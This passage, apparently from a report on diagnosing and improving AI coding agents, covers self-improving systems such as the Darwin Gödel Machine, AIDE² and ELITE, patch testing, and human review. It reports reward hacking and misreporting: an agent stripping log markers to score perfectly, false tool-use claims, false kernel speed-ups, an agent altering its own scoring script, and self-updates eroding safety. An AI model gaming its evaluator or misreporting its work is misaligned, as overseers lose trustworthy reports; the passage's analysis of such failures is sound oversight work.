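A company can make diagnosis easier by recording what the agent read as well as what it wrote. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced a benchmark with traces that include both, and according to *TelemetrySuffBench*, it found that these fuller traces improved fault location by up to 76.5%. The company can also look for patterns across many failures. In Zhang and colleagues' 2025 tests, every method correctly identified which agent made decisive errors most often, though all were usually wrong about the exact step in a single trace.

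### Testing the suspected cause

The best evidence for a cause comes from changing it and seeing whether the failure goes away. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes DoVer, a method that changes the state of a job partway through and reruns it from there. For the editing tool, the agent could convert the customer's file to one-character line endings and change nothing else. If its edits then work, the line endings contributed to the failure.

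A single successful rerun isn't enough to show that a change fixed the failure, because agents don't behave the same way every time. If the agent finishes 30% of these jobs without the change, a single rerun has a 30% chance of succeeding even if the change did nothing. Nine successes in ten reruns with the change, compared with three in ten without it, would be convincing.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how Claude traced a failure after a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the computers. Claude went through the running jobs and tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally have taken two to three days.

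The diagnosis is well supported, because Claude could switch the crash on and off. But Anthropic chose the case and doesn't say how often Claude fails at similar ones. The fault was also in some ways convenient to investigate, because a crash is easy to recognise and the many affected jobs provided plenty of test material. A tool that fails but silently returns "success" for one customer would leave much less evidence.

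Anthropic also tested how well Claude chooses the next step in an investigation, using 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher went in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. Anthropic gave each model only the work up to that moment and asked it what to do next. Another Claude, given the outcome of the session, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51% of comparisons and that of the later Claude Mythos Preview in 64%.

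Those moments favour the models, since Anthropic had picked them because the researcher chose badly. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If w is the share of moments at which the researcher's choice is weak, a model with these results beats the researcher more than half the time only when

0.64w + 0.20(1 − w) > 0.5, or w > 68%.

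This is approximate because the 20% figure covers several models. Few competent researchers make weak choices two-thirds of the time, so the results don't support letting Claude choose the direction. They do support asking it for a second opinion when an investigation has stalled, because weak choices are probably common then.

Even 64% may be an overestimate. The judge knew that the researcher's direction had gone badly, but nobody tried the model's suggestion, which might have gone badly too. A better experiment would carry out both next steps and compare the results.

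### From a diagnosis to a patch

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's repairs to a customer's program from its repairs to itself. A change to the agent has to stay in place after the job and affect later jobs, and it counts as an improvement only if those later jobs go better. The survey describes each change as a candidate, which a person or a program then accepts, revises or discards.

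Better diagnoses seem to produce better candidate fixes. Deng and colleagues gave their diagnoses to Trace2Skill, a program that turns lessons from past traces into reusable instructions for an agent. Accuracy on later test tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when Trace2Skill worked from the traces alone. This evidence is useful because it measures performance after the repair, whereas Who&When measures only agreement with human labels.

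Most of the methods below change the scaffold, not the model. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, note that scaffold changes are typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which the Japanese company Sakana AI developed with academic partners, improves a coding agent by keeping many versions of it. Each round has five steps.

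1. The program keeps an *archive* of agents, which at first contains one simple agent with a few tools.
2. It picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
3. A model reads the parent's log from a failed task and suggests a general improvement, such as a better way to view long files.
4. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a child.
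5. The program tests the child on coding tasks. It adds the child to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Keeping weaker agents can be useful because a change that lowers the score today can make a later improvement possible. For example, a new editing tool might confuse the agent until another change explains how to use it.

Sakana AI reported in 2025 that the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages. The successful changes included finer-grained editing tools and a step that drafts several solutions and chooses among them. The researchers also ran one version that kept no archive and another in which the agent that made the changes never improved, and both did worse. The gain seems to depend on keeping several lines of agents and on letting them change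 how they edit code, although each experiment was too expensive to repeat many times.

The researchers chose the starting agent, the model, the tasks and the rules for keeping a child. They also ran the agents in sandboxes with time limits. But nobody had to approve a change before the next round built on it.

In one experiment, agents sometimes falsely claimed to have used a tool. The researchers had added markers to the logs that helped a program detect such claims, and they then asked the system to reduce the false claims. Salesforce's *Toward Self-Improving Agents* recounts that one variant stopped logging the markers and received a perfect score without fixing the problem.

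This is the same kind of trick as H59's in EURISKO. A reviewer would have had a good chance of catching it, because the patch's stated purpose was to make the agent more truthful, but it changed only what the agent logged. The researchers were able to trace the change afterwards using the archive.

Human review at every round would be slow and mostly pointless, since the search discards many of its agents. The natural time for review is when an agent is about to leave the sandbox to do real work. The reviewer would have to read all the changes in that agent's ancestry together, because the last patch may be harmless only if the earlier ones were. Before that point, only changes to logging, tests or access should go to a person.

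### Better parents and better evidence

A high score doesn't necessarily make an agent a good parent. The Huxley Gödel Machine therefore chooses parents by how well their whole families have done. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, describe the rule. If an agent and all its descendants have solved s tasks and failed f, the program draws a random number from the distribution

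Beta(κ(1 + s), κ(1 + f)),

and the agent with the highest draw becomes the next parent. The average draw is (1 + s)/(2 + s + f), which is close to the family's success rate. The constant κ sets how much the draws vary, so that less successful families still get an occasional turn.

Suppose agent A solved 12 of 20 tasks and its family solved 32 of 100, while agent B solved 9 of 20 and its family solved 65 of 100. Choosing by individual score favours A, but the Huxley machine nearly always picks B because its draws average 0.32 for A and 0.65 for B. Using family results partly addresses a weakness of ordinary before-and-after tests, which can't show that a good patch has made better designs harder to reach. A family's record gives some indication of this, but only after the program has spent resources creating and testing the descendants.

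The Mendel Gödel Machine chooses parents in the same way but can give the agent more evidence for each edit. The Darwin and Huxley machines show the agent one failed task at a time. The Mendel machine can also show it two of its own traces from different tasks, or its failed trace beside another agent's attempt at the same task.

Liu and colleagues explain the benefit with a simple model. Let q be the share of suspected parts that are actually faulty, and s the chance that the agent repairs a faulty part once it has picked it. The chance that an edit fixes something is then

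p = s × q.

Suppose a failed job relied on ten parts of the scaffold, one of them faulty, and s is 80%. Picking a part at random gives an 8% chance of a repair. If another failed job shared only two of those parts, including the faulty one, picking between the two raises the chance to 40%. This works only if both jobs failed for the same reason. If one failed because of line endings and the other because of an expired password, the parts they share may all be sound.

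Liu and colleagues compared the Huxley and Mendel machines using the same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with 200 test runs and 24 edits each.

| Tasks | Starting agent | Huxley | Mendel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, about 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, about 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, with the agents developed on Polyglot | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |

The difference is only three tasks on SWE-bench Verified and about nine on Polyglot. The Polyglot result is more impressive, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had the resources for only a few repetitions. Another result suggests how large the effect of chance may be. When they removed the comparisons between agents, the Mendel machine scored 74.6% on Polyglot, slightly below the Huxley machine, even though it could still compare an agent's own traces. In the simple model, that extra evidence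 should have helped, or at least done no harm.

The bottom row matters more to someone who maintains a real agent. The Huxley machine's changes raised the Polyglot score by 27 points, but the changed agent did no better than the original on harder software problems. The Mendel machine's changes carried over better. A patch can fix the failures that prompted it and still be of little use elsewhere, so AIDE² keeps only changes that still work on held-out tests.

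In these experiments, the agents worked in isolated containers without network access and couldn't see the private tests. People set the tasks, the budget and the starting agent, but again approved none of the edits. Liu and colleagues recommend a new safety review before anyone gives such an agent access to production systems.

### Small repairs for recurring failures

Self-Harness and HarnessFix are more conservative and tie small changes to recurring failures. This is probably the better way to begin for a company with a working product. A small change is easier to read, and a recurring failure gives the reviewer a clear prediction to check. If 40 jobs a week fail because of line endings, a good patch should bring that number close to zero.

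Human review fits between drafting a change and adopting it. The reviewer can check whether the failures share a cause, whether the change addresses that cause, and whether it will affect other jobs. With the Darwin machine, by contrast, a reviewer may receive an agent that scores higher than the original but differs from it in twenty ways, without knowing which changes helped.

Working only from recurring failures has drawbacks. A fault that deletes a customer's database once a year is serious but too rare to reach the top of the list. Small repairs can also miss an improvement that needs several changes at once, which is the reason for keeping an archive. A company could use small repairs for its live agent and run a wider search in a sandbox, where failed experiments don't harm customers.

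Salesforce, a business software company, describes a loop of this kind for its Agentforce agents in an article that also promotes the approach. The system measures an agent's performance, looks for problems and their causes, changes the configuration and tests the result in simulations. People define the measures and limits, and the system keeps changes that improve the measures without breaking the limits. Each confirmed fix becomes a permanent test. Customers can also require a person's approval at any stage.

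Salesforce says it uses these methods itself and is testing them with selected customers. Its account describes how the company intends sign-off to work, but doesn't report how many changes people approved or rejected, or how much the agents improved.

According to Salesforce, manual approval can work for one or two agents, but 10 to 100 agents need "governed autonomy". This is a good reason to automate approval of minor changes, but not of changes to tests or permissions.

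### AlphaEvolve and Google's training code

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, is the example closest to production use. An engineer supplies a program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator that scores each version. Gemini models propose changes, the evaluator runs each new version, and the best ones go into a database that supplies examples for later prompts.

Google used AlphaEvolve on part of the software that trains Gemini. Training involves multiplying large tables of numbers, and the computer has to split each multiplication into smaller pieces. AlphaEvolve looked for better rules for choosing those pieces. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that the new rules made this operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. It also said that such work now took days instead of months of engineers' time.

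Zhou and colleagues don't count AlphaEvolve as a self-evolving agent, because it improves the programs people give it and doesn't change its own scaffold. That distinction is reasonable, but here the program helped train the models that AlphaEvolve uses. The improvement therefore fed back into AlphaEvolve, though only through Google's next round of training.

The gain was small because the operation takes up little of the training time. If making it 23% faster saved 1% of the total, it must have taken up about 5%, so even an instantaneous version would save only about that much. To produce a large effect, the system would have to find similar gains in many other parts of training.

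This job suited automatic repair unusually well because the code's speed is easy to measure and a program can check that the multiplication still gives the right numbers. There is no equally simple test of whether a coding agent has become more helpful. Engineers exercised much of their judgement before the search, when they decided which code AlphaEvolve could change and what counted as better. The remaining human review should come just before the new code enters the training system, when an engineer can still read it and compare it with the old version.

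| Method | What it works from | What people decided | Where an approval gate fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | One failed task and an archive of agents | Starting agent, model, tasks and rules for keeping agents | Before an agent leaves the sandbox |
| Huxley | One failed task, with parents chosen by their family's record | The same, and the number of tests | The same place, with the agent's whole ancestry under review |
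| Mendel | Comparisons between tasks or between agents | The same, and how often to use each comparison | The same place, with both traces shown to the reviewer |
| Self-Harness and HarnessFix | Recurring failures | | Between each small change and its adoption |
| Salesforce's loop | Problems in everyday use | Measures of success, limits and optional approvals | At any stage the customer chooses |
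| AlphaEvolve | Code that an engineer has marked | The code, the evaluator and the decision to use the result | Before the code enters the training system |

### A sample patch proposal

The reviewer needs a short explanation that she can check, whatever method produced the patch. *CUADebug* (2026), a system for diagnosing agents that operate computers, works backwards from the final failure to the step that caused it. It reports that step along with the evidence, a correction and a confidence figure. For a change to the agent itself, the proposal also has to include a prediction of the effect and instructions for undoing the change. The agent should write the prediction before it runs the tests, because otherwise it can present the result as its prediction.

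The proposal below is for the second draft of the editing-tool repair, and its figures are invented. The last row would have been especially useful in the original example, where the new tool failed on files that contained both kinds of line ending.

| Part of the proposal | Entry |
|---|---|
| Symptom | 38 of one customer's last 40 jobs failed. The editing tool returned "success", but the files didn't change |
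| Evidence | The fault appeared in 10 of 10 edits to a three-line test file with two-character line endings, and in none of 10 edits to the same file with one-character endings |
| Suspected cause | The tool finds no match when the line endings differ, and a separate bug makes it return "success" anyway. Confidence: 95% |
| Change | 14 lines in one file. The tool accepts either kind of ending, leaves all other lines as they were, and returns an error if it finds no match. One new test checks the lines outside the edit |
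| Expected effect | This customer's failure rate falls to about the average for all customers. Reported tool errors may rise, because the old tool hid some of them |
| Way to undo it | One command restores the old tool. The scaffold keeps a copy of every file from before the edit |
| Not tested | Files that mix both kinds of line ending |

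## Testing a proposed change

According to the proposal, the editing-tool patch will lower one customer's failure rate to about the average. Tests can check this prediction, but the company also needs to know whether the patch does harm elsewhere. The quickest tests should come first, so that the company doesn't run a day of trials on a patch that crashes within ten seconds.

| Question | Test for the editing-tool patch | What a pass leaves open |
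|---|---|---|
| Does it run? | Load the new tool and make one edit | Whether the edit is right |
| Does it fix the reported failure? | Rerun the customer's 38 failed jobs | Whether other customers' jobs suffer |
| Does it break what worked? | Rerun 200 jobs that the agent completed with the old tool | Whether it helps on new jobs |
| Does it help on held-out tasks? | Run both versions on jobs that neither the agent nor the engineer used while preparing the patch | Whether the agent now takes more risks |
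| Does it change safety behaviour? | Run both versions on jobs that tempt the agent to edit a protected folder or reveal a customer's data | How it behaves in situations the tests don't cover |

As with reruns during diagnosis, when a test reuses old jobs, the company should rerun the old version on them as well as the new one. If the agent has a 90% chance of finishing each of 200 jobs it completed before, about 20 will fail on a rerun, and without that comparison a harmless patch will seem to have broken them.

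Cline, which makes a coding agent, went through part of this sequence. On two tasks, its agent had tried to stop a stuck program with a command that also shut down the agent. A change to the tool's instructions fixed both tasks. Cline then ran all its fixes together on 89 tasks, and the agent solved 77, eight more than before. A second run solved 79, so the gain probably wasn't luck. But the fixes came from failures on those same tasks, so Cline would need different tasks to find out whether they help elsewhere. Cline also couldn't attribute any of the gain to one of the fixes, a change to the model's reasoning setting.

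Patches that look promising to the agent that wrote them often make the software worse. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) gave coding agents four hours to improve an algorithm for training AI, with a rough score to guide them. The agents could submit only source code, which was then run in a clean training run from scratch, and a hidden evaluator scored the result. In 43% of cases, the result scored lower than the original algorithm, although some of these may be cases where the agent submitted nothing.

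### Why the best of many patches looks better than it is

Suppose an agent drafts 20 patches, none of which has any effect, and the company tests each on 200 tasks. The true success rate is 50% throughout. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in each score, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) = 0.0354, or about 3.5 points.

Some patches will score above 50% by luck and others below. On average, the highest of 20 such scores is 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, so the best patch appears to gain

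1.87 × 3.54 = 6.6 points.

An engineer who sees only this patch and its 56.6% success rate may think the agent has improved. If she tests the patch on 200 fresh tasks, its expected success rate is 50%, which is no improvement. The new score is also subject to chance error, but nobody selected it for being high.

A threshold solves the problem only if it allows for the number of attempts. If the company accepts any gain of at least 5.8 points, a single useless patch has a 5% chance of passing, but the best of 20 useless patches has a 64% chance. Running that one patch on a fresh held-out test brings the chance back to 5%. This works only if the engineer doesn't return with another patch each time one fails, because after 20 attempts the held-out test has become another selection test.

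The 6.6-point gain is calculated for an agent that is equally likely to solve every task. If the agent instead has a 90% chance of solving half of the tasks and a 10% chance of solving the rest, its score varies less by chance, and the best useless patch appears to gain only about 4 points.

Picking patches this way also makes useful ones look better than they are. Suppose the real effects of the 20 patches vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best-looking patch then appears to gain about 7.6 points but really gains about 1.8. It is still worth having, but confirming so small a gain takes many runs. Even with 5,000 runs of each version, a 2-point gain is only two standard errors from zero. A patch that should eliminate 38 specific failures is much easier to test, which is another reason to start with small repairs.

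### A rule for accepting a patch

A robotics study from October 2026 shows what a good acceptance rule looks like. In Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Turing Machines*, Claude Opus 5.5 coding agents wrote and repaired the programs that control a simulated two-armed robot in 42 tasks. Each patch went through four steps:

1. The coding agent looked for the fault in a set of development episodes. There it could watch videos of failures and compare the robot's measurements with the simulator's true values.
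2. Two cheap checks ran before any simulation. One confirmed that each stage of the task reached its target, and the other that the arms could make every movement without a collision.
3. The patched program ran on separate validation episodes, which served to select patches.
4. The patch replaced the current code only if it succeeded more often by a required margin.

In symbols, if J is the number of successes on the validation episodes, the rule is

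J(patched) ≥ J(current) + ε,

where ε is larger than the differences that appear when the same program runs twice. Hu and colleagues also protected tasks that a patch wasn't meant to change. New options in shared code were off by default, and the other tasks had to behave exactly as before in the unit tests.

A company can estimate ε by testing its current version against itself. With 200 jobs and a 50% success rate, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 10 jobs, so a margin of 20 jobs would stop about 98% of useless patches. But if the agent submits 20 useless patches, each with its own comparison run, there is more than a one-in-three chance that at least one will pass. The margin should therefore grow with the number of patches.

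Hu and colleagues measured 36 patches against their starting versions and found that few helped, so accepting most of them would have been a poor rule. The finished programs succeeded on 76.7% of validation layouts and 74.9% of test layouts that the coding agents had never used. The small gap suggests that selection hadn't inflated the validation score much.

Those figures are for standard layouts. On tasks designed to test generalisation, the success rate fell from 77.3% on standard layouts to 54.1% on layouts with new objects, rooms and clutter. A held-out test that closely resembles the selection test won't reveal this kind of weakness. For the coding agent, the held-out jobs should include work for new customers and new kinds of files, such as those with mixed line endings.

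### What AIDE² changed in eight days

The most detailed evidence on repeated testing and selection comes from AIDE². The company Weco AI first reported AIDE² on 14 July 2026, according to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026). *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave a full account in September.

In AIDE², an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent. The inner agent receives a program and a score to improve, edits the program until it has used up a fixed budget, and submits one version. In the main run, the outer agent was a research agent that Weco had developed over two years, running on Claude Opus 4.7. The inner agents all ran on Gemini 3 Flash with the same budget, so any improvement in them had to come from their code.

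Each task had a public score, which the inner agent saw as it worked, and a private score on data that it couldn't see. The average private score over all T tasks was the inner agent's grade:

g = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) ÷ T.

A rewrite replaced the current version if its grade was higher. Unlike the robot study, AIDE² required no margin.

In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites without human help, and AIDE² accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for Weco's own agent. In two further runs, AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites. The private scores affected which rewrites were accepted, because about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current version on the public score.

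The accepted rewrites mostly changed how the inner agent searched and what it put in its prompts. The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring attempt. The final version, number 85, chooses among five strategies, such as cautious edits or an aggressive rewrite, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on its best attempt. It also puts a short summary of earlier attempts in its prompts instead of the full history the starting agent included. This made prompts 7 to 50 times shorter by the end of a typical run and left more of the budget for new attempts.

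Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection. Higher scores are better on all four.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Version 47 | Version 85 | Weco's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, programming-contest problems | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench, training models for competitions | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench, machine-learning research code | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
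| WeatherBench 2, a weather-forecasting program | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.40 |

The improvement over the starting agent is convincing, especially since the selection tasks included nothing like weather forecasting. The results against Weco's own agent are more mixed. Version 85 was clearly better on ALE-Bench, but its lead on FML-Bench is well within the margin of error, and the weather result comes from three attempts at a single task. Version 47 did about as well as version 85 on three of the four benchmarks, so luck may explain part of the last two rewrites' higher grades. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that a single rewrite accepted by mistake can misdirect the rest of the search.

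They also tested the agents for reward hacking on *kernels*, small programs that do one calculation on a graphics chip. The agents sped up each kernel in isolation as much as they could, and the researchers then used it to train a real network. They counted a speed-up as false if, during training, more than half of it disappeared or the kernel crashed. The rate of false speed-ups was 55% for the starting agent, 39% for version 47 and 32% for version 85, compared with 39% for Weco's own agent.

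This result is welcome because the selection had not rewarded honest speed-ups. However, the test had only 38 combinations of kernel and network. The fall from 55% to 32% was from 21 combinations to 12, and version 85 beat Weco's agent by only three. Also, not every false speed-up is evidence of an exploit, since a kernel could be faster in isolation without any exploit and still be slower in use.

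Two details of version 85 matter to anyone approving such a system. It contains a rule meant to avoid choosing lucky attempts, but when the researchers replayed the runs, the rule had never changed a choice. It also contains a repair to the evaluation, code the agent added to stop one task's private scoring script from crashing on every case if any single case failed.

Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. But the agent could still change how its own work was scored, and its grade may have risen partly because the scoring script no longer crashed. The four outside benchmarks are therefore better evidence. In a company, such a repair should go to the person responsible for the evaluator, who would then rescore the earlier versions.

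Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each accepted version becomes the code that the next round edits. In the main run, however, Weco's own agent proposed every rewrite. The researchers ran an *ignition test* to find out whether an improved agent is better at making improvements. Version 47 and Weco's agent each took the outer role in three runs of 50 steps, starting from the same inner agent. The average final grades were 0.780 for version 47 and 0.782 for Weco's agent.

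Version 47 got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, while Weco's agent took about 40. Each agent had only three runs, so Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

### How systems come to exploit their evaluators

EURISKO's H59 exploited its evaluator without any intention to cheat, and a long search makes such exploits likely. Suppose one draft in 100 makes a real improvement that raises its score by 5 points, and one in 100 happens to use a loophole that raises it by 20. The chance that at least one draft uses the loophole is 63% after 100 drafts and 95% after 300. Because the search keeps the highest-scoring draft, a longer search is more likely to end up with one that uses the loophole.

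*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which analyses thousands of runs with three leading models, notes that a change can improve an easily obtained measurement while making the real result worse. Using a model as the evaluator also causes problems. Huxiu describes an experiment called Meta-Rewarding, in which a model also judged its own judgements, and its scores gradually drifted upwards.

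More capable models may make this worse, because they are better at finding loopholes. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a commentator's survey, claims that such models exploit evaluators more often and more subtly. It describes an agent that deliberately wrote a program that would fail, so that the error messages would reveal the correct answers.

The four main remedies work against different problems.

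| Remedy | What it catches | What it misses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Changes that help only on the visible tests | Flaws that the hidden and visible tests share | They stopped about a quarter of AIDE²'s rejected rewrites, which had looked better on the public score |
| An evaluator the system can't edit | Tampering with tests, logs or scores | Loopholes in what the evaluator measures | A Darwin Gödel Machine agent got a perfect score by removing markers that a detector needed |
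| Independent reruns | Lucky runs and leftover files | Loopholes that work every time | Cline's second run confirmed its gain |
| Reading the patch | Tricks that are visible in the code | Effects that depend on how the model behaves | Someone reading version 85 could have found its change to the scoring |

Hidden tests have the best evidence behind them, but they don't stay hidden if the system can check its score without limit. If a test of 200 yes-or-no questions reports the exact score, an agent can learn all the answers in about 200 submissions by changing one answer at a time and seeing whether the score rises. When Anthropic had automated researchers submit predictions to a remote scoring program, capping submissions reduced cheating only when the cap was very tight, at around 10 over hundreds of hours. A company can also report only "pass" or "fail" and regularly replace some of the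 questions.

The system must not be able to edit its evaluator, but that restriction wouldn't have prevented the false speed-ups, which came from timing each kernel in isolation. Measuring the kernel inside a real training run solved that problem but took more compute. The equivalent for the coding agent is to check whether the customer kept the bug fix, as well as whether the tests passed.

Reading the patch is especially useful for the few patches that have passed every other check, because the reviewer doesn't have to read every draft. It becomes harder as changes accumulate. Srikanth and colleagues, for example, found their final agents difficult to interpret and couldn't tell which parts produced the gains.

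### Improving an agent without running benchmarks

Repeated testing is expensive, and tests become less informative as they are reused. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (November 2026), Ren, Rong and colleagues proposed ELITE, a method that runs no benchmark tasks during the search. In each round, a model reads the agent's code and suggests seven improvements. The agent implements each one separately, starting from the same version. The model then compares the seven resulting versions, decides which parts work well together, and writes a new version that combines them.

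ELITE automatically checks that the code compiles, that the tools load and that the patch changes only permitted files. The combined version must also handle tool calls in the right order and stop when it should. These checks show whether the agent runs, but not whether it solves more tasks.

The researchers compared ELITE with the Darwin and Huxley machines, running each method three times with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The Darwin and Huxley machines used the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their search, but none of the methods used the other two benchmarks for this purpose.

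| | Starting agent | Darwin | Huxley | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 60.0% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 85.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 64.0% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 73.3% |
| Polyglot | 64.0% | 62.7% | 64.7% | 69.3% |
| Benchmark runs during the search | | 810 | 800 | 0 |
| Time | | 43 hours | 16 hours | 5 hours |
| Cost | | $45 | $30 | $8 |

The Darwin and Huxley machines gained more than 26 points on the SWE-bench Pro tasks that guided them and almost nothing elsewhere. Selection bias can explain at most part of this difference, because ELITE gained nearly as much on SWE-bench Pro without ever using it to guide changes. The starting agent probably had faults that mattered more on those tasks than on others, and all three methods fixed them.

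ELITE's advantage on the other benchmarks appeared in all three runs, but each of those benchmarks had only 50 tasks, so its 8-point lead over the Huxley machine on SWE-bench Verified is a difference of four tasks. The SWE-bench Verified tasks came from only two software projects. In a single run of another variant, the researchers tested the seven drafts on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the best one. The chosen agent scored 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, higher than ELITE, but only 70% and 62% on the other two benchmarks.

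Reading code can establish that a feature exists and that two features don't conflict. In one round, a draft made a tool report whether a command had failed, but the tool timed out on long output. Another draft handled long output but didn't report failures. Reading the code suggested that the two could be combined, and ELITE combined them into a tool that did both. The researchers confirmed that it worked by running it on a command that printed 100,000 lines and then failed.

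Reading the code can't show how the model will use a new feature or whether the agent will solve more tasks. In the run that Ren and colleagues examined most closely, two of the five accepted versions scored lower than the ones they replaced. The search didn't measure scores, so nobody noticed at the time. Without the automatic checks, the average score over the three benchmarks fell to 52%, below the starting agent's 63%. A company could sensibly use ELITE's approach to draft a patch and save its held-out tests for that patch, but it shouldn't release the patch without running them.

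### Gaining skill and losing safety behaviour

An agent can pass every test of skill and still become less safe. Suppose a customer complains that the coding agent keeps asking before it deletes temporary files. The agent saves a rule to delete without asking, and finishes that customer's jobs faster. Later it follows the same rule and deletes a folder that holds another customer's only copy of some data. No one attacked the system or asked it to do anything harmful.

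In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) looked for failures of this kind in personal assistants that could update their own instructions, memory or tools. The assistants did ordinary tasks and revised themselves in response to feedback. The researchers then stopped the updates and compared these assistants with ones that had never updated themselves, using new tasks that could be finished safely. In one example, an assistant that had updated its instructions gave out access information that the recipient didn't need, while its unchanged counterpart did not give it out.

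The self-updating assistants completed more tasks than their unchanged counterparts in all but one of the comparisons, but with all three models tested, they also had safety failures that the unchanged assistants didn't have. The researchers had chosen safety tasks that the unchanged assistants handled safely, then revised them to find versions that the updated assistants failed. This method accounts for part of the difference in safety, so the results show that self-updating can cause these failures but not how often it does. To learn the rate, a company would have to run both versions on safety tests chosen in advance.

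Changes to weights can have the same effect. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that safety declined in every model it tested after the models were trained on data they had generated themselves, and the decline grew with each round. Self-improvement doesn't always make behaviour worse. AIDE²'s rate of false speed-ups fell, although that measures only one kind of behaviour in one system.

Das and colleagues found that monitoring the assistants' reasoning could reduce the unsafe behaviour with few false alarms. The company can use such monitoring alongside safety tests, which cover only situations that someone thought to include.

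The company can easily miss a gradual decline if it compares each version only with the one before. Suppose the agent behaves safely in 98% of 400 test cases, and each patch lowers the true rate by half a percentage point. The measured difference between two successive versions has a standard error of about one point, so no single patch looks harmful. After 20 patches, the rate has fallen to 88%. A comparison with the original version would reveal the decline long before then, so the company should save that version and its safety results as long as it keeps changing the agent.

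## Reviewing changes that an AI wrote

The second draft of the editing-tool patch has passed its tests, and the engineer has to decide whether to approve it. A program can confirm that the tests passed, so her review is useful only if she looks at what the tests can't show.

The reviewer might first check whether anybody wanted the change. The new tool accepts both kinds of line ending, but the customer may have a rule against editing the older files at all. In that case the right fix is to make the agent leave those files alone, and the agent can't learn that from the code.

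The diagnosis may also be wrong even though the failures have stopped. If the agent had made the tool rewrite the whole file whenever it found no match, the customer's failed jobs might all have succeeded, but the bug that returns a false "success" would have remained, and another fault could have triggered it. A reviewer can also notice what the tests leave out, as the engineer did when she saw that the first draft would convert every line ending in a file.

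Finally, she can ask whether people will still understand the software. The change might be the fifth special case the agent has added to the tool this year. Each may be correct, yet nobody on the staff can predict what the tool will do with a new kind of file. Tests don't detect this problem, so the company finds out when something breaks and the agent can't repair it.

### How review became the bottleneck

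Anthropic reports that human code review "has become a new bottleneck" as its staff produce more code with Claude. It doesn't say how long changes wait or how closely people read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives such figures for a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025, that company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI within a year.

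The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 *pull requests* (patches submitted for others to approve) from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in each one's output with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Output per developer roughly doubled. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

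| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote a comment on it | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated reviewer read it | About 19% | About 84% |

These trends cover the whole company and have no comparison group, so they are weaker evidence than the figures on output. They still suggest that the amount of careful reading hardly depends on how much there is to read. Multiplying the shares by the volume shows that the number of pull requests with a written comment rose by about two-thirds, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

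It's harder to say whether this did any damage. The share of pull requests that developers merged into the code barely changed, and the share that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't claim that quality held up.

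Their caution seems right. A steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality once reviewers have become more lenient. The number of reverts can grow even when their share stays flat, because the total number of changes is growing, and reverts don't count faults that nobody has noticed. Neither measure captures code that works today but will be hard to maintain. The AI-written changes that the company labelled may also have been safer than those it did not label. The company had many new projects and no limit on spending, which favoured AI tools, so other companies may see different results.

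AI-written pull requests that people did review also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size.

### Approving without reading

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read every line and found nothing wrong, or may have been careless. One way to find out is to plant a fault and see which reviewers catch it.

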